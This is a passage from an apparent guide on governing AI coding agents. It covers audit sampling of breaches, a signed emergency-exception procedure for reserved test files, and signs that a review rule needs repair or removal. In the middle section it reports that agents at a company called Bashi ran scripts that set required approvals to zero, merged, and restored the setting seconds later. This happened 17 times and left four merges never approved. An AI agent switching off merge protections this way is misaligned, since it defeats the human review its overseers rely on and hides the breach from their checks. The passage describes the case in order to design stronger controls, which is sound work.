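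If the auditor finds no breaches in 59 changes, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. If she finds one, that upper limit rises to 7.8%. A larger sample can include a few breaches and still keep the limit at 5%. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 5.0% for two breaches in 125 items.

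All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every breach she looks at, because the calculation covers only whether breaches end up in the sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, also separates that question from how the auditor treats the breaches. If she recognises only half of them, a sample of 59 has a 78% chance of exposing one, and she would need 119 to reach 95%. If she looked only at GitHub's approval records, as in the first step at Bashi, she might recognise none, however large the sample.

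### Exceptions for emergencies

Most emergencies don't require agents to write reserved files. If the shop is paying customers twice, an agent can fix the code in `src/` immediately, and an engineer can correct a sentence in the specification or a number in a test within minutes.

Sometimes writing by hand would cause a real delay. Suppose the shop's payment provider shuts down on a Friday evening and the shop has to switch to another. The helper functions in `tests/acceptance/` imitate the old provider, so every acceptance test fails, and an agent could rewrite the helpers in a few minutes. Priya asks a keeper for an exception and records it:

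```
Exception 7
File:         tests/acceptance/helpers.py
Reason:       Payment provider has shut down
Requested by: Priya Shah
Granted by:   Tom Reed, keeper
Text by:      Claude Code
Granted:      Friday 4 December, 21:40
Expires:      Saturday 5 December, 21:40
Rewrite due:  Friday 11 December, by Priya
```

1. The keeper who grants the exception must be a person, and not the one who asked for it.
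2. Priya reads the agent's code, signs the commit and writes `Exception: 7` in the message instead of `Written-by-hand: yes`.
3. The merge gate accepts the agent's work only in the listed file and only until the exception expires. Every other check stays on, including the keeper's approval.
4. By the following Friday, Priya writes new helpers from the specification and the provider's documentation, without editing the agent's version. She then closes the exception.
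5. If she misses the deadline, the gate blocks all other changes to `tests/acceptance/` until she has finished.

The team has to build the exception into the gate beforehand, because otherwise someone will switch the gate off. Bashi's agents did this repeatedly. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The next day the team recorded an emergency change, and scripts began removing the protection before each merge and restoring it afterwards. Over these few days 17 merges broke the rule, and four of them never received approval, even later.

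Anyone who checked the settings before and after one of these merges would have found them correct. The team therefore needs a record of every change to its protection settings, with the time, the reason and the person responsible. Bashi's GitHub plan didn't give API access to such a record, so Manji had to reconstruct one from the change log and transcripts.

### When to repair the rule and when to drop it

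**Approvals arrive within seconds.** A 500-word page takes about two minutes to read, so an approval after ten seconds suggests that nobody read it. The team should first exclude repeat approvals, which can be quick because the diff may not have changed. At Bashi, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because of later commits, and 29 of those commits only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. An engineer described the effort of approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero".

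If the fast approvals are mostly on large changes, the team should fix the rule by requiring smaller changes. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* attributes superficial reviews to oversized AI-generated changes, and says these reviews weakened the company's guarantee that a second person checks the code. If people approve even short changes unread, the team should stop counting those approvals as evidence of review. A human-written file can stay reserved, because its author may still have done the work. If agents write a file and people only approve it, a careless approval leaves no human contribution, so the team should label the file agent-written.

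**Reserved files stay the same for months while the code changes.** Two commands give a rough comparison:

```
git log --since='6 months ago' --oneline -- spec/ | wc -l
git log --since='6 months ago' --oneline -- src/ | wc -l
```

A result of 0 and 400 might be fine if the shop hasn't changed its refund policy. The engineers should ask the managers whether it has, and compare a few recent changes in customers' experience with the specification. If the file is out of date but people still consult it, they should repair the rule by naming someone to update the file and giving that person time to do it. If engineers already tell agents to ignore the file, they should stop reserving it for humans and either delete it or let agents maintain it as a description of the code.

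**Exceptions become routine.** The reasons for the exceptions matter more than the number. If five in a row were for renamed variables, the rule is too broad, and the team can permit that kind of edit. If they were all for the same file, agents are probably its real authors, and the team should move it to the approved level. If they were for different files and always for lack of time, the team should shorten the list of reserved files until people can keep up. Overdue rewrites are a worse sign than frequent exceptions, because they leave agent-written text in files that everyone believes people wrote.

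**Authors can't explain their own rules.** If only one engineer struggles to explain a rule she wrote, she can rewrite it. If several do, the team should find out why before adding another control. If nobody can give a current reason for reserving the file, the team should drop the reservation.

Dropping a rule openly is better than keeping one that people ignore, and some teams no longer require human review. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team whose members may review pull requests but don't have to, because agents now do almost all the reviewing. Other teams narrow the rule. Willison reports that the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

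If the refund team drops a file's reservation, a person should change the file's level in `AI_POLICY.md` the same day and remove the checks that no longer apply. The engineers should also stop using the file as an independent standard for agents' work. If they let agents write `tests/acceptance/`, for example, they need another way to check that a customer who returns everything gets £45 back, such as placing a real order and returning it themselves.
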